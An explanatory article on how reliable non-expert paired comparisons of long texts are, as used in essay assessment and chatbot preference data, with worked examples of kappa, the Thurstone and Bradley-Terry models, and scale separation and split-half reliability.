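# The reliability of non-expert paired comparisons of long texts as preference data

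## What does it mean for a choice between two texts to be reliable?

A paired comparison is one judge's choice of the better of two texts. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one thing alone. For instance, people differ when they guess an object's weight, but mostly agree on which of two objects is heavier. Education researchers now use paired comparisons to score essays, and AI developers use them to train and rank chatbots. Many of the judges are non-experts, with no training or experience in assessing the kind of text they compare. Whether their choices are reliable depends on which of at least four meanings of "reliable" is used.

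In *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* ("CJ" is comparative judgement, "L2" a second language), judges compared pairs of essays by learners of English. The 48 essays in the first experiment averaged about 570 words and all responded to the same claim, that university degrees are too theoretical to be worth much in the real world. A judge saw two of them side by side and answered the question "Which of the two texts is a more advanced piece of second-language writing?"

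Comparisons of chatbot answers usually involve shorter texts. In an example from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a participant compared two answers to why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant picked one that rambles but traces the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky, over a single confident sentence claiming that Lucifer is a planet.

One choice carries little information, so researchers collect many. In comparative judgement, judges compare each essay with several others, and a statistical model (usually the Bradley-Terry model) turns the wins and losses into a score for every essay. AI developers use people's choices between chatbot answers as preference labels to train a reward model, which learns to predict the answer people would pick and can then be used to train a chatbot. When the two answers come from different chatbots, developers can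 also use the wins and losses to rank the chatbots.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

1. Self-consistency: a judge who sees the same pair again makes the same choice.
2. Agreement: two judges who see the same pair choose the same text.
3. A stable ranking: two separate groups of judges put the texts in the same order.
4. Validity: that order matches the quality which the comparisons are meant to measure.

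These look like the rungs of a ladder, but each can hold without the next.

Researchers seldom measure self-consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten paid participants from the online platform Prolific judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, so the overall figure could easily be ten points too high or too low, and chance could account for the gap between "much" and "slightly". Still, 68% is low for people judging answers to their own questions.

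*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes another check, on theoretical grounds, which is whether someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. Asking judges for their reasons is a poor substitute for either check. Wu asked 50 Prolific participants to justify their choices and, 200 times, secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. The participant who had preferred the Venus answer then praised the other one for its accuracy. Someone could miss a swap and still make the same choice next time, so this doesn't measure self-consistency, but it does make a fluent reason weak evidence of a settled preference.

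Judges can be self-consistent without agreeing with each other. A judge who always prefers the longer essay and a judge who always prefers the shorter one are perfectly self-consistent but never agree. Real experts also have different preferences, though less extreme ones. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, note that experts differ in how much they value answering the question, covering the content and developing an argument. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found similar differences among experts ranking long research reports written by AI systems. One expert's preferences most closely followed relevance and coverage, while another gave far more weight to whether the cited sources supported the claims.

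Judges can agree on most single pairs and still produce an unstable ranking if there are too few comparisons. Suppose each of 50 essays appears in only two comparisons, and judges agree on four pairs in five. The rankings from two halves of the panel would still differ a good deal, because each half would have seen each essay about once. A panel of teachers and a panel of students might also rank the essays differently, even if the judges within each panel agree well.

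The reverse case, a stable ranking from shaky single choices, is the main reason for using the method at all. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used an AI model to write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked 51 practising lawyers to compare them. A single choice favoured the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. It matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, though this is agreement about levels of quality, since the lawyers generally saw different documents from each level. Pooled by task, the same choices gave an order whose average rank correlation with the intended one was 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. Simple arithmetic predicts something of the kind. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels in each task, and if every choice is right with probability 0.669, independently of the rest, a majority of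 17 is right about 93% of the time. (With only three levels to put in order, this is not a severe test.)

A direct test of stability has two separate groups judge the same texts. Jones and Davies describe one such test, in which the two groups' scores for 18 test responses correlated at 0.896. More often, researchers split one panel at random and correlate the scores from the two halves (split-halves reliability), or use the fitted model to estimate how much of the spread in scores is not measurement error (scale separation reliability). Not every split-half figure comes from splitting the judges. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of where readers prefer to see advertisements in chatbot answers, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966, but these come from splitting the conversations. They do not directly show that a second group of judges would give the same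 result.

A ranking can be perfectly stable and still measure the wrong thing. In the legal study, the better documents also tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after regenerating the weaker document to reverse which was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. They add that length may be part of quality in law, because a thorough document needs more space. But if the extra length is padding, two groups that both favour longer documents will produce the same wrong ranking.

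Researchers examine validity in two main ways. Concurrent validity is how well the scores match another accepted measure, such as expert marks against a rubric (a written set of criteria). Construct validity is whether judges base their decisions on the intended features rather than on, say, handwriting. Scores can be highly reliable but match another measure only modestly. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reviews earlier work by Steedle and Ferrara, whose scores for American high-school essays had a reliability of about 0.89 but correlated at only about 0.66 with rubric marks.

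### Agreement rate, kappa and ties

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two judges choose the same text. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%, so many researchers report kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one judge picks the left-hand text with probability a and a second judge picks it with probability b, their chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). When both judges split their choices evenly between the two sides, chance agreement is 0.50, and an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46.

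The same 73% agreement gives a lower kappa when both judges favour the same side. If both pick the left-hand text 70% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.58 and kappa is only 0.36. Splits this uneven do occur. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns expert judgements of aesthetic quality, the share of comparisons that went to option A ranged from 52.8% for one judge to 70.0% for another. *PairPref* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test materials were properly controlled comparisons. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0.000 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. That kappa is correct, but it does not mean that the annotators often disagreed.

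Ties make agreement even harder to interpret. Some researchers forbid them, some drop them before analysis, and some count "tie" as a third answer, as Ai and colleagues do because they consider indifference informative. Suppose two judges agree on 55% of pairs. If ties are not allowed and choices split evenly, kappa is 0.10, barely above chance. If "tie" is a third answer and the judges use all three equally often, chance agreement is one third and kappa is about 0.33. Frequent ties can also inflate the raw agreement rate, as Ai and colleagues point out. Two judges who each answer "tie" 80% of the time, and split the rest evenly, would agree on 66% of pairs by chance.

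Hwang and colleagues show how much an agreement rate can depend on how ties are counted. Their experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a tie from one expert and a preference from the other counted as a disagreement. They report that the figure rises to 82.9% when such cases get half credit. But half credit could add at most half of the remaining 45 points, for a total of 77.5%, so the counting must have changed in some other way, perhaps by giving these cases full credit.

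The same researchers collected agreement figures from other evaluations of long AI-written reports. These include agreement rates of 68% and 84%, and a kappa of 0.87, which would correspond to about 94% agreement if choices split evenly without ties. Ranking the judges in these studies by such numbers would be a mistake, because agreement also depends on ties and on which texts are compared. Hwang and colleagues compared six AI systems, several of them close in quality, and agreement rose substantially when they kept only three clearly different ones.

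### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate describes two judges. Someone who wants to use the choices usually cares more about how often one judge is right, and under some strong assumptions the first figure gives the second. Suppose that one text in each pair really is better, and that each judge picks it with probability p, independently of the other. The judges agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². So

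agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If A is the agreement rate, then accuracy is p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. An agreement rate of 0.73 therefore gives an accuracy of about 0.84. With an even split, 2A − 1 equals kappa, so accuracy depends on the square root of kappa, and fairly good judges can produce a kappa that looks poor.

| Agreement rate | Kappa (even split, no ties) | Implied accuracy p |
|---|---|---|
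| 55% | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 66% | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The equation has a second solution, p = 0.16, because two judges who are each right 16% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time. Inferring p = 0.84 therefore requires assuming that the judges do better than chance and are equally accurate. If their accuracies differ, the agreement rate A satisfies 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are the two accuracies. For example, a non-expert who agrees on 73% of pairs with an expert who is right 95% of the time is right about 76% of the time.

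Three further assumptions are more doubtful. One is that all pairs are equally hard, when in fact judges find it harder to choose between texts of similar quality and disagree more about them. If 46% of pairs were so easy that nobody erred and the other 54% so close that everyone guessed, the agreement rate would still be 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73, but accuracy would also be 0.73. Any other mixture with the same agreement rate gives an accuracy between 0.73 and 0.84, provided that judges never do worse than guess, so the formula gives an upper limit on accuracy.

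The assumption that judges err independently is no safer than the assumption of equal difficulty. If two judges both always choose the longer text, they agree every time and the accuracy estimated from the formula is 100%, but they are right only as often as the longer text is better. Shared habits like this raise the estimate, as unequal difficulty does.

The most basic assumption is that one of the two texts is better. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists several sources of disagreement besides error: the item may be ambiguous, the annotator may be unsure, opinions may genuinely differ, or more than one option may be correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of decision-making research to argue that people often form a preference only when asked, based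 on whatever is salient at the time, especially when the task is ambiguous or involves values. A judge may then have no settled preference to report, but someone who picks A in 75% of contexts still has a weak preference that developers could reasonably use.

Agreement rates alone cannot show whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because they make random mistakes. Suppose that on every pair 84% of people firmly prefer one text and 16% firmly prefer the other. Two people drawn at random will agree 73% of the time, though neither has made a mistake. Asking the same people to judge the same pair again could distinguish the two explanations. People with firm tastes would nearly always repeat their choices, whereas people who independently pick the better text with probability 0.84 each time would repeat them only 73% of the time. This is a good reason to collect more repeat judgements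 than researchers usually do.

### Experts, peers, non-experts and crowdworkers

An expert has training or experience in assessing the kind of text being judged. This might be a trained rater or language teacher for learners' essays, or a practising lawyer for legal documents. The 51 lawyers in the legal study had between 3 and 35 years of experience. A peer is someone at about the same level as the writers, such as a fellow student, and is usually not an expert in assessment, even when they know the subject. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, describe two common designs in education. In one, a few experts judge many texts, and in the other, students judge each other's.

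Who counts as a non-expert depends on the material and on the researcher. The "novices" in one study of second-language essays were undergraduates training to teach English, who know a good deal more about such essays than the general public. Hwang and colleagues counted the same small group of researchers as "deep" experts on questions they had written from their own research and as "near" experts on other questions close to their field. It also depends on what the raters are asked. The Prolific participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* said which answer to their own query they would rather receive, which nobody is better placed to judge.

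"Crowdworker" describes how a judge was hired rather than what the judge knows. Hwang and colleagues found their experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, on the freelancing platform Upwork. An unscreened crowd also contains some experts, since people from many occupations sign up. If one crowdworker in twenty had taught writing, a random panel of twenty would include at least one such person about 64% of the time. The crowd's average judgment therefore combines expert and non-expert judgments, and its agreement with experts will partly reflect how many of the crowdworkers are experts themselves.

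## How do the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models turn choices into scores?

Judges disagree more about texts of similar quality, so how often one text beats another depends on how far apart they are in quality, as well as on which is better. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models use these win rates to estimate a score for each text. In both models, the probability that one text beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

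Suppose judges compare three essays, A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times and A beats C 8 times. A has 15 wins from its 20 comparisons, B has 10 and C has 5. These counts are enough to rank the essays. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models also estimate how far apart the essays are, and they still work when essays have been compared with different sets of other essays, which is the usual situation.

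### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

A judge who compares the same two texts twice may choose differently the second time. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone explained this by supposing that a text's perceived quality varies from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever text seems better at the time. In his model, perceived quality follows a normal distribution. The mean is the text's score, S, and the standard deviation, σ, which Thurstone called the "discriminal dispersion", measures how much perceived quality varies.

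The difference between two such impressions also follows a normal distribution, so the win rate reveals the distance between the two scores:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of comparisons won by text 1 (0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, 0.84 for 80%). The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them within a single comparison. Thurstone gave two reasons why r might not be zero. A judge in a generous mood may think both texts better than usual, which makes r positive. An unusually good text may also make the other look worse, which makes r negative and exaggerates the difference. He expected this contrast effect to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting specimens.

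The full formula has too many unknowns to be practical. Even if r is the same for every pair, n texts have 2n − 1 unknowns and only n(n − 1)/2 win rates to estimate them from, so the method needs at least five texts. Thurstone therefore set out five cases. Case I is the full formula for one judge who compares each pair many times, and Case II applies it to a group of judges who each compare each pair once. Case III sets r to zero. Case IV adds the assumption that the dispersions differ only slightly, and Case V makes them all equal. If σ is the unit of measurement, Case V reduces to

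S₁ − S₂ = √2 × x₁₂

Case V is the version that most people now mean by the Thurstone model. Thurstone himself thought it suitable for "rather coarse scaling", and warned researchers not to assume equal dispersions without testing them. An example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows what can go wrong. Impressions of specimen B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, so Case V would put equal gaps between them. The true gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Something similar could happen with long texts, if judges' impressions of an uneven essay vary more than their impressions of a uniformly mediocre one. (In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later described a criterion for deciding whether a set of data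 calls for Case III or Case V.)

The simplest unit for the three essays is the standard deviation of the difference, which removes the √2. The win rates then give A − B = 0.52, B − C = 0.52 and A − C = 0.84. These can't all be true, because the first two imply that A − C is about 1.05. A least-squares fit with B set at 0 gives A a score of about +0.46 and C about −0.46. In Thurstone's unit, the dispersion of a single essay, the scores would be about +0.65 and −0.65.

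### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each text a positive strength, π. The probability that text i beats text j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

In the Bradley-Terry model, a text of strength 2 beats a text of strength 1 two times in three. The score s is the natural logarithm of the strength, so the log-odds that text i beats text j are sᵢ − sⱼ. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

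The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models are closely related. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many derivations of the Bradley-Terry model, including one that starts from Thurstone's idea that a judge's impressions fluctuate. If the fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed with a longer upper tail, instead of a normal one, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. An impression that averages many small stimuli will be roughly normal, whereas one that depends on the strongest stimulus will often be roughly Gumbel. Thurstone's model may therefore fit better when a judge weighs up a whole essay, and Bradley-Terry when the judge goes by its best moment, though it would take a great many comparisons to tell.

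To fit the model, researchers usually look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable (maximum likelihood). If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities. For the three essays this product is

L = p_AB⁷ (1 − p_AB)³ × p_BC⁷ (1 − p_BC)³ × p_AC⁸ (1 − p_AC)²

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B, and so on. If all three essays had the same score, every choice would have probability one half and L would be (1/2)³⁰. The best-fitting scores make the same choices about 35 times more probable.

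No general formula gives the best scores directly, but Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, describes a simple procedure that Zermelo devised:

1. Give every text a strength of 1.
2. From the current strengths, calculate how many wins each text should expect against the opponents it faced.
3. Multiply each text's strength by its observed wins divided by its expected wins.
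4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths stop changing.

At the start, each essay has 10 expected wins. A won 15, so its strength rises to 1.5, and C won 5, so its strength falls to 0.5. With these strengths, A should beat B 60% of the time and C 75% of the time, for a total of 13.5 expected wins. This is still below 15, so A's strength rises again, to 1.67. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the table shows each round's strengths divided by B's.

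| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 1 | 0.47 |

Taking logarithms puts A at +0.76, B at 0 and C at −0.76. Newman also gives a rearranged version of the procedure that reaches the same answer faster. In simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it needed about 12 rounds, compared with about 1,270 for Zermelo's version. Either version is adequate for a few hundred essays.

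The Bradley-Terry scores look quite different from the Thurstone scores of +0.46 and −0.46, but the predictions are almost the same (both models fitted here by maximum likelihood):

| Pair | Observed | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone Case V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| B beats C | 70% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| A beats C | 80% | 81.9% | 82.1% |

The two models differ only in their units, except when the texts are very unequal. Near an even match, each extra 0.1 of score difference raises the win probability by about 2.5 percentage points on the Bradley-Terry scale and about 4 on the Thurstone scale, so Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.6 times as large for the same win rates. For two texts 5 Bradley-Terry units apart, that model predicts an upset about once in 150 comparisons, while the Thurstone model, with scores 1.6 times smaller, predicts one in about 1,100. Few assessments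 of essays could detect this difference. Researchers in education mostly use Bradley-Terry, and Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, suggest that this is because it belongs to a family of models they already use for exam questions.

### What the scores mean

Adding 100 to every score would not change the differences between scores or the predictions based on them, so the zero point is a convention. The example puts B at 0. *Ludometrics* (2018), a work on measuring luck in games, makes the scores add up to zero, and *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) makes the strengths add up to 1. A score of +0.76 means that an essay should beat an essay at 0 about 68% of the time, not that it is good. If two schools each fit a model to their own essays, a +1 from one school is not comparable with a +1 from the other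 unless some essays or comparisons link the two sets.

The size of the differences also depends on the judges. If a careless panel compared the same essays, the win rates would be closer to 50% and the scores closer together. Kinnear and colleagues give 1.5 to 3.5 as the typical range for the standard deviation of Bradley-Terry scores in comparative judgement. An essay one standard deviation above another would win about 82% of the time at the bottom of that range and 97% at the top. A wide spread could mean very different essays, very consistent judges or both. (It can also mean too few comparisons, for reasons given below.)

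In the Bradley-Terry model, once we know which texts were compared, each text's number of wins contains all the information about the scores. It makes no difference which of its opponents a text beat, even if some were stronger than others. If a text beats a strong essay and loses to a weak one, the unexpected win and the unexpected loss cancel exactly. At the best-fitting scores, each text's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

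When every pair of texts is compared equally often, ranking the texts by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. When some pairs are compared more often than others, each text's wins must still match its expected wins, but the expected number depends on which opponents it met and how often. Suppose judges had compared B with C 40 times instead of 10, and B had won 28 of these, the same 70%. B would then have 31 wins to A's 15. A would still rank first, about 0.73 above B, because a text with B's score would be expected to win many of 40 comparisons with C.

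### Texts without a finite score

If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, its estimated score would be infinite. Any finite score would mean fewer than 20 expected wins, so a higher score would always fit better. A text that never wins gets a score of minus infinity for the same reason. This happens often when there are few comparisons. A text that wins each comparison with probability 0.8 will win ten out of ten about 11% of the time.

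As Newman explains, a unique set of finite scores exists only if a chain of wins leads from every text to every other text. If A beat B and B beat C, for instance, then C must have beaten A or another text whose own chain of wins leads back to A. If judges compare essays only within each of two classes, the data can't show how far apart the classes are. A single comparison between the classes isn't enough either, because the losing class would still have no win over the other.

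A common remedy is to add a little invented data. Newman's version gives each text two imaginary comparisons with an average text whose score is 0, one won and one lost. This pulls every score towards 0. In the example, A's score falls from 0.76 to 0.69. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, its score would be about 2.3 instead of infinity. The remedy also gives finite scores when texts from two classes were never compared with each other, but only by assuming that the classes have about the same average, and whether they do may be what the school wanted to find out.

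### Standard errors and bias

Thirty comparisons are not many, and the scores in the example are quite uncertain. Standard errors come from how sharply L falls as the scores move away from their best values. If a small change to a score makes the observed choices much less probable, the score is fairly precise. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the information about the difference between its two texts, where p is the probability that one of them wins. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.15 for A against C and only 0.01 for a pair where one text wins 99% of the time. (Adaptive pairing tries to exploit this by matching texts of similar estimated quality.)

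In the example, the gap of 0.76 between A and B has a standard error of 0.57, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.9. The interval includes zero, so these data are not enough to tell whether A is better than B. The gap between A and C is 1.51 with a standard error of 0.62, so its 95% interval excludes zero. Four times as many comparisons would halve these standard errors. Only differences between scores have meaning, so the standard error of a single score depends on the reference point. The standard error of A's score is 0.57 when B is fixed at 0, but 0.35 when A is measured from the average of all three essays.

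These standard errors are approximations that work best with plenty of data. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a full probability distribution for each score and each rank, which can show, for instance, how likely an essay is to be in the top ten. This method requires a prior assumption about how the scores are spread, which will matter most when there are few comparisons.

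Maximum-likelihood scores also tend to be too far apart, even when they are finite. Suppose A really beats B 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. In ten comparisons, A might easily win 6 or 8 instead of 7. Six wins give an estimate of 0.41 and eight give 1.39, which average 0.90 rather than 0.85. Overestimates are further from the true difference than underestimates, and this matters more when there are fewer comparisons. The exaggerated spread also inflates scale separation reliability, so the scale looks more reliable than it is.

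Hamilton and Tawn tested four corrections in simulations with 100 texts and 20 comparisons per text. The usual correction in comparative judgement, which the assessment platform No More Marking uses, moves extreme win counts slightly inwards, so that ten wins out of ten become 9.7. When the computer paired texts at random, all four corrections removed much of the bias. When it paired texts with similar records so far, the usual correction and two others did not. The fourth, which still removed much of the bias, adds a tiny, equal number of wins in both directions to every pair of texts. Many published studies used the No More Marking platform, and Hamilton and Tawn complain that authors seldom state which correction they applied. Scores and reliabilities from different studies may therefore not be strictly comparable.

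### What the models assume, and what a cycle does

Both models assume that quality has one dimension, that judges are interchangeable and that their choices are independent. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true of people reading essays.

If quality has one dimension, a single number per text is enough to predict every comparison. Suppose instead that text A beats text B 7 times in 10, B beats C 7 times in 10 and C beats A 7 times in 10. Each text wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each text in every pair. The scores would be the same if A had always beaten B, B had always beaten C and C had always beaten A. The judges may have had a clear preference in every pair, but no set of scores can represent all three preferences.

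A few cycles are no reason to doubt the model, which implies only that cycles in both directions are equally common. Even if the fitted scores in the original example were exactly right, three single choices, one for each pair, would form a cycle about one time in six. With ten comparisons per pair, chance would produce a misfit as large as the 7-out-of-10 cycle only about 3% of the time. With a hundred comparisons per pair and the same win rates, chance would not plausibly explain the misfit.

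Hamilton and colleagues give an example in which one surprising result disturbs the scores without making them all equal. Five teams play each other once. A beats B, C and D but loses to E, which loses to everyone else. A and B both have three wins, so they get the same score even though A beat B. D and E each have one win, so they also share a score even though D beat E.

The model can fit badly even when the scores look normal. Suppose A beats B 10 times out of 10, B beats C 10 times out of 10, and A and C win 5 each against each other. The win totals are again 15, 10 and 5, so the scores are still +0.76, 0 and −0.76. But the model now predicts that A beats C 82% of the time, although they tied. Researchers can catch this by comparing predicted with observed win rates if the same pairs meet often enough, but they usually don't. Hamilton and Tawn note that a school submitting 100 texts to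 No More Marking would normally make about 1,000 comparisons. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so about four in five never meet.

Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law applies ideally to one observer who judges each pair several hundred times. Nobody will read the same two essays that often, so researchers pool the choices of many people as if the judges were interchangeable. Thurstone thought this reasonable unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of the material. Judges of essays may well be split like this, since even experts value different things.

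A split panel can create a cycle even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank the essays A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the panel then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. All three scores come out equal, just as they would if the essays were equally good and everyone guessed. (Some extended models estimate a separate weight for each judge, though a weight can't reconcile rankings like these.)

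Choices aren't independent when they share a cause that isn't reflected in the scores. If one judge made all ten comparisons of A with B and chose the same essay every time, we would learn little more about the rest of the panel from those ten choices than from one. The standard errors would be far too small because the choices are counted as ten separate pieces of evidence. A shared preference for longer essays is a worse problem because it shifts the scores themselves, and more comparisons won't correct that.

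Purely random choices are less harmful. If some judges choose at random, every win rate moves towards 50% and the scores move closer together, but the expected order stays the same. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the outcomes with random ones and found little effect on the ranking. This is encouraging for using non-experts, but only if their errors are random.

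### Ties and running updates

The standard models have no place for ties. The simplest solution is to count a tie as half a win for each text. Newman also describes a model by Davidson (1970) that gives ties a probability of their own:

P(tie) = 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

The number ν (nu) controls how common ties are. If ν is 0.5, a third of comparisons between equally good texts end in a tie, and the share falls as the gap in quality grows. With the strengths from the example, about 28% of comparisons between A and C would end in a tie. A tie still counts as half a win for each text when Davidson's model estimates the scores, but the model also uses the frequency of ties to predict how often judges will decline to choose.

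The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, applies the Bradley-Terry formula as a running update. It doesn't fit all the results together. After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected result comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. One Bradley-Terry unit is therefore about 174 Elo points, and essay A would be about 131 points above essay B. K sets how far one result can move a rating. If K is 32, A gains about 10 points for beating B and loses about 22 for losing to it. Since A should win 68% of the time, the gains and losses balance on average, and the ratings stay roughly where they are.

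Elo ratings depend on the order of the results and give recent games more weight than old ones. This is useful for chess players, who improve and decline. An essay doesn't change between comparisons, so the latest one should get no extra weight, and fitting a model to all the choices at once makes better use of them.

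## How many comparisons does a dependable scale need?

With random pairing, about 20 comparisons per text usually give a scale that a second panel of similar judges would roughly reproduce. Published recommendations range from 10 to 41, partly because researchers had different aims and partly because the number needed depends on how much the texts differ in quality, which nobody knows beforehand. If a computer chooses the pairs adaptively, the usual measure of reliability can be badly misleading.

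The number of comparisons per text counts every comparison that includes that text. Each comparison involves two texts, so 100 essays with 20 comparisons each require 1,000 comparisons. Some papers instead divide the total number of comparisons by the number of texts, which gives 10 here. Confusing the two methods means collecting half or twice as much data as intended.

### Scale separation reliability

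Scale separation reliability (SSR) estimates the share of the variance in the fitted scores that is not measurement error:

SSR = (observed variance − mean squared standard error) / observed variance

The observed variance is simply the variance of the fitted scores. If it is 4.0 and the squared standard errors average 0.8, then SSR is (4.0 − 0.8) / 4.0 = 0.80. The remaining variance of 3.2 is the estimate of how much the texts really differ. (Some software reports a separation index G, the ratio of the true standard deviation to the typical error. Here G is 2, and SSR is G² / (1 + G²), which is again 0.80.)

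If the model is right, an SSR of 0.80 means that the fitted scores correlate at about 0.89 (the square root of 0.80) with the true scores, and that scores from a second panel of the same size would correlate at about 0.80 with the first panel's.

SSR comes from Rasch measurement, a family of models for exam questions. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, point out that nobody had systematically checked whether it meant the same thing in comparative judgement. SSR is calculated from standard errors, which are too small when choices share a cause, such as one judge's fondness for a particular essay. This makes SSR too high, especially when a few judges each make many comparisons.

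### Split-halves reliability

Split-halves reliability (SHR), the correlation between scores from two random halves of a panel, depends less on the model. Researchers usually repeat the random split 100 or 1,000 times and report the mean or median correlation. If judges value different things, the two halves will tend to disagree and SHR will fall.

SHR understates the reliability of the full panel's scores, because each half has only half the comparisons. The usual correction is the Spearman-Brown formula:

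corrected reliability = 2 × SHR / (1 + SHR)

An SHR of 0.70 becomes 1.40 / 1.70, or about 0.82. The formula follows if doubling the data halves the error variance. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 7 and the errors from half the judges have a variance of 3. The two halves then correlate at 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.70. With all the judges, the error variance falls to 1.5 and the reliability rises to 7 / (7 + 1.5), or about 0.82.

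Psychologists use this formula for tests with many questions, and Kinnear and colleagues say its rationale doesn't apply when researchers split the judges rather than the questions. The objection seems less serious than it sounds, since the derivation above only requires the two halves to resemble each other and to err independently. Independence is the more doubtful requirement. Verhavert and colleagues note that the software avoids repeating pairs, so what one half of the panel judges depends on what the other half judges. They suspect this makes the correlation between halves somewhat too high.

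Verhavert and colleagues compared SSR with these correlations for 26 groups of assessors. They concluded that SSR is a good measure of split-half reliability and can also stand in for the correlation between two panels. However, they used a generous standard, regarding a difference of up to 0.3 as small, so an SSR of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.50 would meet it.

Kinnear and colleagues had more data. They requested the original comparisons for 102 papers and obtained 101 datasets from 41 papers and reports, about three quarters of them from education. The median dataset had 40 items and 22 judges. SSR exceeded 0.70 in 95% of the datasets, but SHR did so in only 67%. In the 64 datasets known to have used non-adaptive pairing, the two measures correlated at 0.86. Their fitted line gives an SHR of about 0.58 when SSR is 0.80. Correcting for the smaller halves with the Spearman-Brown formula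 raises this to about 0.73, so SSR still seems to overstate reliability slightly.

Individual datasets can be much less reliable. In one with only nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 but SHR was 0.26, or 0.41 after the Spearman-Brown correction. The SSR alone would have made the scale look acceptable, so SHR is well worth calculating for a small panel of non-experts.

### Three recommendations

Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 assessments, which averaged 84 texts (range 6 to 1,089) and 29 judges (range 4 to 127). An SSR of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per text, and an SSR of 0.90 took 26 to 37. Reliability was more likely to reach a plateau, where further comparisons add very little, when the judges were experts or peers than when they were novices. This suggests that the number of comparisons that is ample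 for teachers may not be enough for novices, though novices may still be able to produce a reliable scale.

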